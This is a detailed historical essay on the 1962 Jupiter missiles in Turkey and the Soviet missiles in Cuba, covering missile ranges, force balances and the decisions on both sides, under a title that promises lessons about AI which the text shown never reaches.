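# The Missiles in Cuba and Turkey in 1962, and What They Suggest about Placing AI Capability near a Rival

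## The two deployments and the forces behind them in 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, and most historians regard it as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. It began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba, about 150 km from Florida, and ended when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The United States already had nuclear missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and President John F. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw those as well.

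Each superpower had placed strategic weapons in another country, close to its rival. This is called forward deployment, and the country where the weapons are placed is the host state. In 1962 the host states were Turkey and Cuba.

### Missile range and the need for nearby bases

Rocket engines drive a ballistic missile through the first part of its flight. After that it coasts and falls towards its target without power. The distance it covers depends on the strength of its engines and the weight of its payload, and engineers gain distance by stacking rockets on top of each other in stages. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, sorts ballistic missiles into four classes by maximum range:

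- short-range, under 1,000 km
- medium-range, 1,000 to 3,000 km
- intermediate-range, 3,000 to 5,500 km
- intercontinental (ICBMs), over 5,500 km

The boundary between the two middle classes is loose. A table in the National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) starts the intermediate class at 1,000 km. *Turkish and Italian IRBM's* (Tyler, 1962), a State Department memorandum, used both labels for the Jupiter, the American missile in Turkey.

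Moscow and Washington are nearly 8,000 km apart, so only an intercontinental missile could fly from one country's heartland to the other's. Such missiles were new and scarce. The first Soviet model, the R-7, took twenty hours to prepare for launch and could not stay on alert for more than a day, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), a tally of the nuclear weapons both sides had during the crisis. The Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles. Norris counts more than 550 R-12s and R-14s, the medium-range and intermediate-range types that NATO called the SS-4 and SS-5, and thinks many were aimed at Europe. They could not reach Washington from their bases in the western Soviet Union, but an R-12 launched from western Cuba, less than 2,000 km from Washington, could arrive in about 13 minutes. The United States had the same advantage in Turkey, where the Jupiter base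 near Izmir was roughly 2,100 km from Moscow, well within the missile's range.

### The missiles in Turkey and Cuba

The fifteen Jupiters in Turkey were the smallest part of an American deployment in Europe that also included thirty Jupiters in Italy and sixty Thors, a similar type of missile, in Britain. The Soviet Union planned to send 80 ballistic missiles to Cuba, and about half arrived. The table uses Norris's figures. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

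| | Jupiter in Turkey | R-12 in Cuba | R-14 meant for Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 15 | 42 delivered (6 for training only), with 24 launchers; 48 planned | 32 planned, with 16 launchers; none arrived |
| Range | about 2,800 km (1,750 miles) | 2,080 km (1,300 miles) | 4,500 km (2,800 miles) |
| Warhead yield | 1.4 megatons | 1 megaton | 1 megaton |
| Operational | first missiles November 1961, last March 1962 | 6 to 8 launchers by 28 October 1962 | never |
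| Who held the warheads | US Air Force | Soviet forces | Soviet forces; 24 warheads reached Cuba but stayed aboard ship |

Other sources differ slightly on the Jupiter. Tyler gave its yield as 1.45 megatons and its range as about 1,500 miles. That range agrees with Norris if Tyler meant nautical miles. Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, dated the missiles' readiness to about July 1962, but the Air Force history that Norris quotes is more exact and gives 5 March as the date the last launch position was ready.

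Turkey owned its Jupiter missiles, but the United States owned their warheads. As Bernstein describes this "dual key" agreement, a launch required the approval of both governments and an order from NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American. On 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy told the public about the missiles in Cuba, the US Air Force handed the squadron over to Turkish crews but kept the warheads. In Cuba, the Soviet Union controlled the ballistic missiles, their warheads and their launch crews. The Soviet force there numbered almost 42,000, about four times the American intelligence estimate, and included a missile division of nearly 8,000 men.

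The Jupiters were also much closer to being usable than the missiles in Cuba. In November 1962 Tyler found that 80 per cent of the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy were normally ready to launch at 15 minutes' warning, though Bernstein later wrote that they took hours to fire. On the day of Kennedy's speech, Soviet crews in Cuba had not yet fuelled or aimed any of their R-12s or fitted them with warheads.

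Of the 158 nuclear warheads that had reached Cuba by 24 October, only 60 were for the R-12 and R-14 missiles. The other 98 were for tactical weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for use against forces in or near a battle. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 50 to 60 miles, twelve for Luna rockets and six for Il-28 bombers. American officials did not know that any of these warheads were on the island.

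### The balance of long-range forces

Each superpower could also launch nuclear weapons at the other from home or from the sea. The American totals changed daily because Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was rushing to ready everything it had. Norris counts 132 ICBMs under its command at the start of the alert on 22 October and 182 at the peak on 3 November. The peak figure includes nine missiles that crews had fitted with live warheads at a test and training base in California. Bombers ready for use rose from 653 on 19 October to 1,479 on 4 November. Seven submarines carried another 112 Polaris missiles. Norris estimates that, with every weapon made ready, the United States could have sent more than 3,500 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union.

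For the Soviet side, he relies on Sergei Karlov, a historian of the Soviet missile forces, who counted 42 ICBMs. Two were reserve R-7s intended for space launches, which crews fuelled and armed during the crisis. About 160 long-range bombers could have carried some 270 weapons. Soviet submarines also had ballistic missiles, but these had a range of at most about 640 km and played no part in the crisis. In total, 300 to 320 weapons could reach the United States, most of them on bombers that would have had to get past American and Canadian air defences.

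These Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones. The CIA believed at the time that 60 to 65 Soviet ICBMs were operational. Later American assessments reduced the number to 44, plus six training launchers with some operational capability, and one account gives only twenty. Norris also found little evidence of how many Soviet bombers were armed and on alert. On any of these counts the American lead was very large. It was about four to one in ICBMs at the peak and roughly twelve to one in usable weapons. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Cuban deployment, recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers estimated it at about seventeen to one. American cities were still vulnerable, since a single one-megaton warhead would have killed hundreds of thousands of people in any of them.

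### The missile gap

American voters had heard nearly the opposite. After the Soviet Union tested the first ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviets were building long-range missiles sooner and faster than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, traces this belief to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, misleading Soviet announcements and the real success of the Soviet tests. Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

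The forecasts were far too high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, though Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the number at four. Part of the trouble was that the public debate compared analysts' estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States actually planned to build. In the CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'* (1968), an internal talking paper, agency staff accepted that their estimates had contributed to the scare but denied that the estimates had caused it.

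Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, telling a television audience in October 1960, as the Democratic candidate for president, that the Soviet Union was going to be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Within a year of his taking office, spy satellites and other intelligence had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy now worried that foreign governments might believe what he had said in the campaign. In October 1961 he had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, give a speech setting out the real position. Kennedy edited the speech line by line, according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. It made Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles useless, and historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

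### Washington and Havana

Cuba had its own reasons to want protection. Fidel Castro's revolutionaries took power in January 1959, and his government seized American oil companies and other businesses and harshly repressed dissent. The United States imposed sanctions and cut diplomatic relations. In April 1961 it landed CIA-trained Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, and the invasion failed. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the historical literature, puts most of the blame on President Kennedy. Eisenhower had approved some training of exiles, but the landing plan took shape under Kennedy, who disliked it but let it go ahead. The failure strengthened the belief in both Havana and Moscow that Washington meant to overthrow Castro, and in November 1961 Kennedy's government began Operation Mongoose, a secret programme to do so. Morgan describes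 its aim as toppling or killing Castro. A Mongoose paper of July 1962, which Thomas Blanton quotes in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, listed the option of using "a provocation" followed by American military force. American troops also rehearsed removing a fictional Caribbean dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, always denied that the administration intended to invade, but after seeing the Mongoose files in 1989 he said that in a Cuban leader's place he might have expected it.

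### The crisis from 14 to 28 October 1962

Popular accounts of the crisis cover thirteen days, from Kennedy's first briefing on 16 October to Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw on 28 October. But American bombers and missiles stayed on heightened alert for more than three weeks after that, and the last Soviet tactical warheads left Cuba on 1 December. Khrushchev had already ordered ships to turn back when the naval blockade began on 24 October, and the famous "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described that day never took place. The nearest confrontation he could have meant involved vessels more than 500 nautical miles away.

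- **14 October:** An American U-2 spy plane photographs missile sites in western Cuba.
- **16 October:** Kennedy sees the photographs and gathers the group of advisers later known as ExComm.
- **19 October:** The Air Force starts moving more than 600 tactical aircraft to the south-eastern United States.
- **21 October:** The general who would direct an air strike tells Kennedy that it would probably miss some of the missiles.
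- **22 October:** Kennedy reveals the missiles on television and announces a naval "quarantine", his name for the blockade on weapons shipments.
- **23 October:** Khrushchev orders some of the ships bound for Cuba to turn back.
- **23 October:** A Soviet freighter reaches Cuba with 68 more nuclear warheads, hours before the blockade begins.
- **24 October:** The quarantine takes effect, and Strategic Air Command goes to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for war.
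- **25 October:** American intelligence discovers Luna rockets in Cuba.
- **26 October:** Khrushchev warns Kennedy by letter that neither of them could stop a war once it had begun.
- **27 October:** The Soviet government demands that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.
- **27 October:** Soviet air defences shoot down a U-2 over Cuba, and another U-2 strays into Soviet airspace.
- **27 October:** A Soviet submarine captain, under harassment from American destroyers, orders his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo.
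- **27 October:** Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately offers the Soviet ambassador the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey.
- **28 October:** Khrushchev agrees to dismantle the missiles in Cuba, in return for a public American pledge not to invade and the secret promise about Turkey.

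## How American Jupiter missiles came to Turkey

When Robert Kennedy offered to remove the Jupiters in October 1962, the last of them had been operational for less than eight months. The policy that put them in Turkey was nearly five years old, and two presidents had doubted it but let it continue.

### A missile that needed foreign bases

The United States decided to build intermediate-range missiles before it had anywhere to put them. In early 1955 a panel of President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers reported that engineers could develop a missile with a range of 1,700 miles more quickly and surely than an intercontinental one. *The Other Missiles of October* (Nash, 1997), a history of the Jupiters, explains that a missile with that range would almost certainly need bases in friendly countries. That September Herbert Hoover Jr., the under-secretary of state, wondered whether any ally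 would accept the missiles, but the National Security Council left the question out when it ordered a study of the programme. By December Eisenhower had given them the highest priority, which they shared with intercontinental missiles. The programme produced two nearly identical missiles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter.

Eisenhower made the first offer to Britain, promising it Thor missiles in March 1957. He did so partly to repair relations after the two governments fell out over the British and French attack on Egypt in the 1956 Suez crisis. He told the British that the weapon had enormous psychological importance, though he still tended to discount its military value.

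The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. NATO's heads of government met in Paris on 16–19 December to restore confidence in the alliance, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, offered intermediate-range missiles to the other members. The preparations were hasty. In November General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had relayed the chiefs' warning that the United States might make commitments it would later regret. Washington wanted the missiles in Europe quickly because its other missiles were not ready. Sever, in *Yeni Bulgular Işığında 1962 Küba Krizi ve Türkiye*, a Turkish study of the Jupiters' part in the crisis, notes that American planners did not expect working ICBMs until June 1959 or Polaris submarines until late 1960.

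### The search for hosts

The allies approved the offer in principle, but most then declined it. Sever writes that the missiles would make any host state a target and that nobody had settled who could order a launch. The Soviet government also threatened countries that might accept. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had the task of choosing sites. In a November 1962 memorandum, the State Department called this a euphemism for finding someone who would take the missiles. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, has published the memorandum.

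The United States negotiated with France first. The talks took about half of 1958 and failed because Charles de Gaulle's government insisted on national control of all nuclear weapons on French soil. Italy signed in March 1959, after domestic opposition and changes of coalition had delayed an agreement. Turkey was the most eager candidate, but Norstad and the State Department expected a violent reaction from Moscow if they began with a country on the Soviet border. Norway feared that the missiles would make the Turks dangerously bold. Sever traces that fear to the autumn of 1957, when Turkey reacted very strongly to Syria's growing ties with the Soviet Union.

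On 2 January 1959 Norstad told the Greek and Turkish military representatives at NATO that he was ready for formal talks, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He approached both countries on the same day because of their rivalry, especially over Cyprus. Greece eventually refused. The delays with Turkey came from the American side.

Some of the objections were about money. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a February meeting at which State Department officials heard estimates as high as $120 million for each squadron of fifteen missiles. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the charge to the military aid budget would be nearer $60 million. Each squadron would also need about 1,250 Americans at first, roughly half of them military personnel. Quarles raised the possibility of protected sites in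 the Turkish mountains, but the Air Force wanted to be near a major port, and the missiles went to Çiğli airfield, outside Izmir. In *Letter From Secretary of Defense McElroy to Secretary of State Dulles*, Neil McElroy dismissed the financial objection as a matter of bookkeeping between the Air Force and the aid programme.

The political doubts were more serious. Henry Owen, of the State Department's policy planning staff, warned in a top-secret memorandum that the United States could not easily take the missiles back if an irresponsible government came to power in Turkey. He also feared that Turkish crews might fire them in haste or by mistake and start a general war (National Security Archive, 2019). Douglas Dillon, an under-secretary of state, told his superior that Owen's colleagues and the department's Near East bureau were "not very happy politically" (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary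 of State for Economic Affairs (Dillon)*). Dillon still recommended going ahead once the department had settled the financing.

### Soviet protests and Eisenhower's comparison with Mexico

Moscow began to protest months before there was an agreement. *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey* (Criss, 1997), the fullest account of the Turkish side, describes a note from spring 1959 in which the Soviet government asked Turkey to explain press reports about the missiles and hinted at measures to defend the Soviet Union's southern border. On 25 June the Soviet government proposed a Balkan zone free of nuclear weapons, accused Turkey and Italy of giving in to American pressure, and urged both to reconsider. Turkey replied on 13 July that nobody had forced it, that it had a right to defend itself with the most advanced weapons, and that the plan would take such weapons from Turkey while leaving Soviet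 ones in place. The last point was fair, since Soviet bombers and missiles based outside the Balkans could still have reached Turkey.

Eisenhower also had doubts, at first about Greece. On 3 June, after reading of Soviet objections to missiles there, he sent McElroy a list of questions (*Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Secretary of Defense McElroy*). He asked whether the Greeks had really requested the weapons and what the United States would gain by putting them in a country "both small and exposed". He reminded McElroy that the United States had promised not to talk any ally into accepting them.

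Two weeks later, Eisenhower put the objection more broadly. Dillon reported in *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Herter* that on the morning of 17 June the president had worried aloud about "offensive bases in weak countries" close to the Soviet border. Eisenhower said he could understand the Soviet reaction and compared the bases to hypothetical Communist missile bases in Mexico and Cuba, where Castro had been in power for less than six months. Later accounts often mention only Mexico.

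In the same conversation Eisenhower said he did not want to retreat in the face of Soviet threats. According to another record of the meeting, which Criss quotes, Dillon argued that it would be very serious to abandon the plans "apparently under threat from Khrushchev", and that treating Greece and Turkey differently from other allies would cause trouble, particularly with the Turks. He also thought that missiles near the border might push the Soviet Union to take disarmament seriously. Criss thinks the Soviet protests probably contributed to Greece's hesitation. In Washington the protests made officials less willing to cancel the plans, because doing so would have looked like giving in.

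### The agreement of autumn 1959

The American embassy received authority to open negotiations with Turkey on 10 September 1959, and by the 15th it had reported that the Turkish government accepted the American draft, apparently without change. The foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu, was eager to sign before he left for the United Nations in New York on the 19th. Khrushchev was touring the United States that month, and Criss suggests that Zorlu wanted to show him that nobody could bully Turkey. Herter, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, advised against letting the visit delay the agreement, and Eisenhower approved.

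Sources disagree about when the agreement was signed. Criss dates the signing to 18 September, and an editor's note to Herter's memorandum dates it to the 20th, without publicity. Sever and the National Security Archive give 28 October, and one historian whom Criss quotes says that Eisenhower postponed the signing until after Khrushchev had gone home. A quiet signing in September would fit most of these accounts, since Criss also gives 28 October as the date the agreement came into force.

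After the Americans had decided to replace the Jupiters, Turkey's representative at NATO complained over dinner that his country had been pressured to take missiles that most allies had refused, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey*. The record of 1959 gives this complaint little support, because Turkey had told Norstad it was willing to take the missiles before it received a proposal. But as early as April 1956, the American embassy in Ankara had wanted to share more information with the Turks so that they would be readier to accept "special weapons" and large American forces.

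### Why Turkey's government wanted the missiles

Prime Minister Adnan Menderes and Zorlu made the decision more or less alone. Both saw Turkey as surrounded. Khrushchev had threatened Britain and France with nuclear attack during the Suez crisis, and a coup in Iraq in 1958 had replaced a friendly monarchy with a regime they regarded as leftist. Menderes wanted to invade Iraq until the Americans dissuaded him. East Germany was broadcasting Turkish-language propaganda into the country. The government believed that the Soviet Union would target Turkey with or without the Jupiters, so it counted the missiles as protection and gave little weight to the extra danger.

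Turkey also valued the missiles for the rank they gave it within NATO, since nuclear missiles were prestigious and few allies had them. Bernstein adds that a submarine would have done less for Turkey's rank, because the Jupiters were visible and Turkey had some say over their use.

Criss gives as much weight to money. By 1958 Turkey was in a deep economic crisis, with shortages, inflation and a balance-of-payments deficit of about $350 million a year. Foreign aid that year came to $359 million. The United States supplied $234 million, nearly two-thirds, and the rest came from West Germany, Britain, the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. The Office of the Historian's *Operations Coordinating Board Report* describes the $359 million as aid promised in support of a reform programme that Turkey had agreed to in July 1958. Many Turks feared that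 this help would stop if the superpowers made peace. In January 1958 an editorial in the newspaper *Vatan* warned that the United States might lose interest in Turkey's welfare if it reconciled with Moscow.

Criss reasons that a missile base gave Turkey some insurance, because Washington would be slow to abandon a country where it had spent so much and stored its own warheads. Criss puts the American spending at $100 million per squadron, more than two-fifths of the year's American aid. NATO had already spent over $200 million on infrastructure in Turkey, including about $90 million on airfields and $60 million on fuel installations. Even so, Turkey had no fully operational airfield in May 1959, because it could not pay its share. The defence ministry needed 104.9 million lira ($12 million) for infrastructure that year and had set aside only 23 million ($2.5 million).

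The link between aid and the missiles is an inference, which Criss calls only plausible. The government's later behaviour makes it easier to believe. *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Seydi, 2010) describes how Menderes turned to Moscow for money when American aid fell short. By April 1960, he and Khrushchev had announced plans to visit each other, but the army overthrew Menderes on 27 May, before either visit took place. Alparslan Türkeş, one of the officers behind the coup, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet ambassador then offered $500 million a year if Turkey would leave NATO. The new rulers turned down the offer and kept the missile agreement.

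### The objectors and the public

Few Turks in official positions opposed the Jupiters, and those who did had little effect. Admiral Sezai Orkunt told Criss in 1992 that he and his colleagues in the defence attaché's office in Washington had sent the general staff many reports on the strategic and political dangers. When he became the staff's director of intelligence in the 1960s, he looked for the reports and found none. Criss concludes that someone had probably destroyed them, though the only evidence is Orkunt's recollection some thirty years later. Other officers expressed their opposition through the project's code name, Ibrahim II, which alluded to the only Ottoman Sultan Ibrahim, whom people remembered as a madman.

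The sharpest criticism in parliament concerned a general cooperation agreement that Turkey and the United States had signed in March 1959, rather than the missiles. The agreement committed them to resist aggression "direct or indirect". Bülent Ecevit, a young opposition member who later became prime minister, attacked it because he feared that Menderes could use the word "indirect" to call in American troops against his opponents at home. İsmet İnönü, the opposition leader, who had kept Turkey out of most of the Second World War, did not object to the Jupiters once they became public. Criss thinks he would have objected if the government had allowed a debate beforehand.

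Turkey's parliament had little to debate, because a constitutional change of May 1959 let the government put agreements with the United States into effect on signature and seek parliament's approval within six months. The government missed that deadline with the March agreement, which reached the foreign affairs committee only in February 1960. By one account, the government had presented the missile agreement at a session in October 1959, but Criss found no trace of that session in the parliamentary minutes.

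Newspapers wrote about "rockets" and "guided missiles" and rarely used the word "nuclear". Officials encouraged this vagueness. Washington told its embassy in Ankara not to give any information about the number, type or location of the missiles, and not to confirm or deny that warheads were present in any country. In late October 1959 the Turkish press reported a State Department announcement that the missiles could carry nuclear warheads, but no Turkish public document of the time mentioned the warheads themselves.

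### The case against the Jupiters

A nuclear missile deters an attack only if the enemy expects it to survive long enough to be fired. The Jupiters stood at fixed sites, above ground and without hardened shelters, in a country that bordered the Soviet Union. They ran on liquid fuel, which made a quick launch doubtful. Bernstein writes that their skin was so thin that a sniper's bullet could have disabled one.

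In a secret report of 11 February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, called the Jupiters obsolete and their retaliatory value "highly questionable". The committee expected the Soviet Union to "take out these bases on the first attack" unless NATO struck first. It urged the government not to start building the five launch sites in Turkey and to send a Polaris submarine instead. The submarine carried sixteen missiles, one more than the whole Turkish squadron, and would have been very hard for Soviet forces to find.

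If the Jupiters could not survive an attack, their main military use was in a first strike, meaning an attack designed to destroy enough of the enemy's nuclear forces to limit retaliation. Soviet planners could draw the same conclusion. In an April 1961 cable, published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the State Department described two ways that missiles meant to prevent a war could help to start one. Turkish crews might fire them during a local incident against American wishes, or Soviet leaders, fearing such a launch, might feel compelled to destroy them first in a grave crisis.

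Supporters of the deployment had a military case, though a weaker one. Norstad told the Turks that the missiles were militarily important, and for a few years they would add to a NATO force that had very few other weapons of their range. Bernstein could not find Norstad's full reasoning. Norstad may have hoped that a frightening weapon near the border would discourage small provocations, or he may have valued the Jupiters as a symbol of the American commitment.

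### Why Kennedy went ahead

When Kennedy took office, the United States had agreed to place Jupiters in Turkey but had not yet installed any. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for him, led a task force that recommended offering Turkey the protection of Polaris submarines instead. On 29 March 1961, Kennedy asked the State and Defense Departments and the CIA to look into it. The April cable outlined an approach in which the Turks could have more aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, patrol boats and trucks if they gave up the Jupiters. If they insisted on the Jupiters, they would get less of the other equipment, because Washington had capped its worldwide military aid at $1.6 billion.

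Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, raised the matter soon afterwards with Selim Sarper, the Turkish foreign minister, in Ankara. Sarper objected that his government had just won parliament's approval for Turkey's share of the costs, and that it would be very embarrassing to announce that the missiles were not coming. He said cancelling would also damage morale unless Polaris submarines were already in the Mediterranean, and they would not be there before spring 1963. If Rusk made the offer as the cable described it, Sarper was passing up more conventional aid to get the missiles. That would be evidence against money as the main motive, at least for the government that followed the coup.

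Kennedy agreed to wait. On 3 and 4 June he met Khrushchev in Vienna, where they clashed over Berlin and Kennedy came away feeling bullied. On 22 June George McGhee, a State Department official, told the White House that the deployment should continue. His reason was "primarily" that cancelling it after Khrushchev's hard line at Vienna might look weak. He also cited Sarper's reaction and Norstad's support for the missiles, which had made it unlikely that anyone could persuade the Turkish military to do without them.

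Bernstein found no document in which Kennedy gave his own reasons, but thinks McGhee's report probably reflected them. He also notes that Kennedy put the review under the State Department, which worried more about offending Turkey than about provoking Moscow. The deployment was also becoming harder to stop, because deliveries began while officials were still discussing whether to cancel. Six shiploads of missiles and equipment went to Izmir between April and September 1961.

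Nash calls Kennedy's choice "a careless, timid drift with the existing flow of policy". "Timid" seems fair, but "careless" is harder to accept, since Kennedy had ordered a review and his officials had worked out a substitute and recorded their reasons for giving it up. Their mistake was to treat the political damage from cancelling the deployment as certain and the danger of going ahead as remote.

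In mid-August 1961 a team of 275 technicians from Chrysler, the car company that built the Jupiter, moved from the finished Italian sites to Turkey. All five launch positions, with three missiles each, were working by March 1962, though construction of the supporting facilities continued until that December.

### The disputed order to remove the missiles

After the crisis, several people close to Kennedy said or implied that he had wanted the Jupiters out long before October 1962 and was dismayed to find them still there. Robert Kennedy suggested in his memoir that his brother had been trying to remove them since 1961. Kenneth O'Donnell and David Powers, two of the president's aides, wrote that he had ordered them removed five times. According to Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, Kennedy raised the question in early 1962, Rusk found in May that the Turks still objected, and in the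 summer Kennedy rejected the department's case for further delay.

Bernstein tested these memories against the documents. The closest thing he found to an order is a memorandum of 23 August 1962, in which Kennedy had the Defense Department consider "What action can be taken to get Jupiter missiles out of Turkey?" It was a request for options, with a meeting to review progress about nine days later. Henry Rowen, a Defense Department official, recalled no discussion of the Jupiters at that meeting, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser who had signed the memorandum, could not remember any action on it. George Ball, the under-secretary whom Kennedy had supposedly overruled that summer, also gave Bernstein reason to doubt there had been an order.

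Events in Turkey also make it unlikely that commanders had orders to remove the missiles. According to an Air Force report on the second half of 1962, which Criss cites, Turkish crews were training on schedule and the builders were finishing their work. The Americans handed the first launch position to the Turkish Air Force on 19 October, three days after Kennedy saw the photographs from Cuba.

Bernstein was writing in 1980, when many files were still secret. But Sever, working with records opened since then, also found that Kennedy had asked for a study and that nobody had reached a decision by October. Kennedy may have told someone in conversation that he wanted the missiles gone, and his aides probably later remembered a wish of that kind as an order.

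The August memorandum, which Kennedy issued in response to new Soviet activity in Cuba, also shows that this activity had revived his interest. In the same list, he asked for studies of whether the United States should declare that it would not tolerate forces in Cuba that could launch a nuclear attack on it, and of how to destroy such forces if they appeared.

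## How Soviet missiles came to Cuba

When Kennedy asked on 23 August 1962 what to do if nuclear forces appeared in Cuba, Khrushchev had already decided to send them. He had won his colleagues' approval in May, and Soviet ships had been carrying troops and equipment to the island since July.

Historians can now follow the operation from the Soviet side in some detail. In May 2022 Russia's Ministry of Defence declassified a set of top-secret papers about it. *Blundering on the Brink*, a guide from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, introduces translations of more than thirty of them. In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article also titled *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok used these papers and newly opened Communist Party records to argue that the operation was a badly planned gamble. Vandenbroeck's *When The Past Does Not Go Away* reproduces much of the article's text.

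### The decision in May 1962

Soviet leaders had approved a much smaller arms package for Cuba on 12 April. Morgan describes it as more than a hundred V-75 anti-aircraft missiles, a battery of Sopka coastal-defence missiles and a training mission of 650 men. None of these weapons could reach the United States. Moscow was worried at the time about losing Castro's trust. He had pushed out Aníbal Escalante, a senior official of Cuba's revolutionary party whom the Soviet leaders liked, and Escalante had fled to Moscow with reports that Chinese influence was growing in Havana. China was by then competing with the Soviet Union to lead the world's communist parties.

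According to his memoirs, Khrushchev got the idea of sending nuclear missiles to Cuba during a visit to Bulgaria in mid-May. On 21 May, the day after the visit ended, he proposed it to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The notes of that meeting, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), cover Cuba in a few lines. They start with how to help Cuba "remain firm", then list a joint defence treaty with Castro and nuclear missiles under Soviet command. The Soviet Union would place the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards. The last remark before the practical instructions is "This will be an offensive policy."

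Three days later, Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Zakharov, the chief of the general staff, proposed sending 40 launchers for R-12 and R-14 missiles, with about 44,000 troops to operate and protect them (Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*). The Presidium approved the plan the same day. General Semyon Ivanov, who ran the general staff's operations directorate, recorded that the vote was unanimous and that the approval was subject to Castro's consent (Ivanov (1962), in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum*). Khrushchev signed the plan and had fifteen other leaders sign below him. According to the account that Vandenbroeck reproduces, this was meant to stop them from disowning the plan if it failed.

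Some officials had doubts despite the unanimous vote. Morgan writes that Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy in the government, was the only one to oppose the idea openly in the Presidium. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had warned Khrushchev that it would cause a political explosion in the United States. Khrushchev did not consult his intelligence analysts or his assistant Oleg Troyanovsky, who had grown up in the United States and expected a hostile reaction. Troyanovsky later said that when an idea took hold of Khrushchev, he tended to see it as "a sort of cure-all".

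### Khrushchev's motives

Soviet leaders told one another that the missiles were for the defence of Cuba, and Khrushchev raised the idea under that subject on 21 May. In September, Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962) told the commander in *Memorandum to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces in Cuba* that his task was to prevent an enemy landing. They described the purpose of the deployment as joint defence against aggression towards both Cuba and the Soviet Union, which allowed for a wider aim than protecting Cuba.

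The best evidence of Khrushchev's motive comes from the Presidium meeting on the evening of 22 October, when members knew that Kennedy was about to speak but not what he would say. Khrushchev told them that "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba", according to the National Security Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 60* (1962). He had little reason to mislead them, since they had signed the plan.

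Khrushchev's later explanations are weaker evidence. On 30 October he told Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, that the Soviet Union had achieved its objective by getting the United States to promise not to attack Cuba, and in January 1963 he wrote to Castro that the missiles had been there to defend the revolution. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), which describes both documents, notes that he misled Novotný about how the crisis had ended by claiming to have dropped his demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. By then the promise not to invade was the only gain he could mention in public, so it suited him to say it had been the aim all along.

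Khrushchev had good reason to fear an American invasion of Cuba after the Bay of Pigs and the American exercises in the Caribbean. But long-range missiles were an odd way to prevent one. Morgan points out that several of Khrushchev's aides, and Cuban officials too, urged him to announce a defence pact and send only conventional weapons. American invaders would then have faced more than 40,000 Soviet troops. Khrushchev could even have added tactical nuclear weapons without threatening American cities. Morgan concludes that the long-range missiles made Cuba less safe, because their discovery was likely to provoke the attack that Khrushchev wanted to deter.

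The choice of weapons is easier to explain if Khrushchev also wanted to repair the nuclear balance. His advisers told him that catching up with the United States in intercontinental missiles would take years, whereas the R-12s and R-14s he already had needed only a base within range. Forty launchers in Cuba would nearly have doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could hit the United States in a first salvo. In the May plan, Malinovsky and Zakharov also suggested that each of the five missile regiments could later add a third battalion with four launchers, bringing the total to 60. It is hard to see why defending Cuba would have required so many.

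The May notes do not mention the nuclear balance, unless "offensive policy" refers to it, so the evidence for this motive is the weapons themselves. Khrushchev may not have separated the two aims. Morgan cites Radchenko's view that missiles within range of American cities would have both made an attack on Cuba riskier and reduced Soviet nuclear inferiority.

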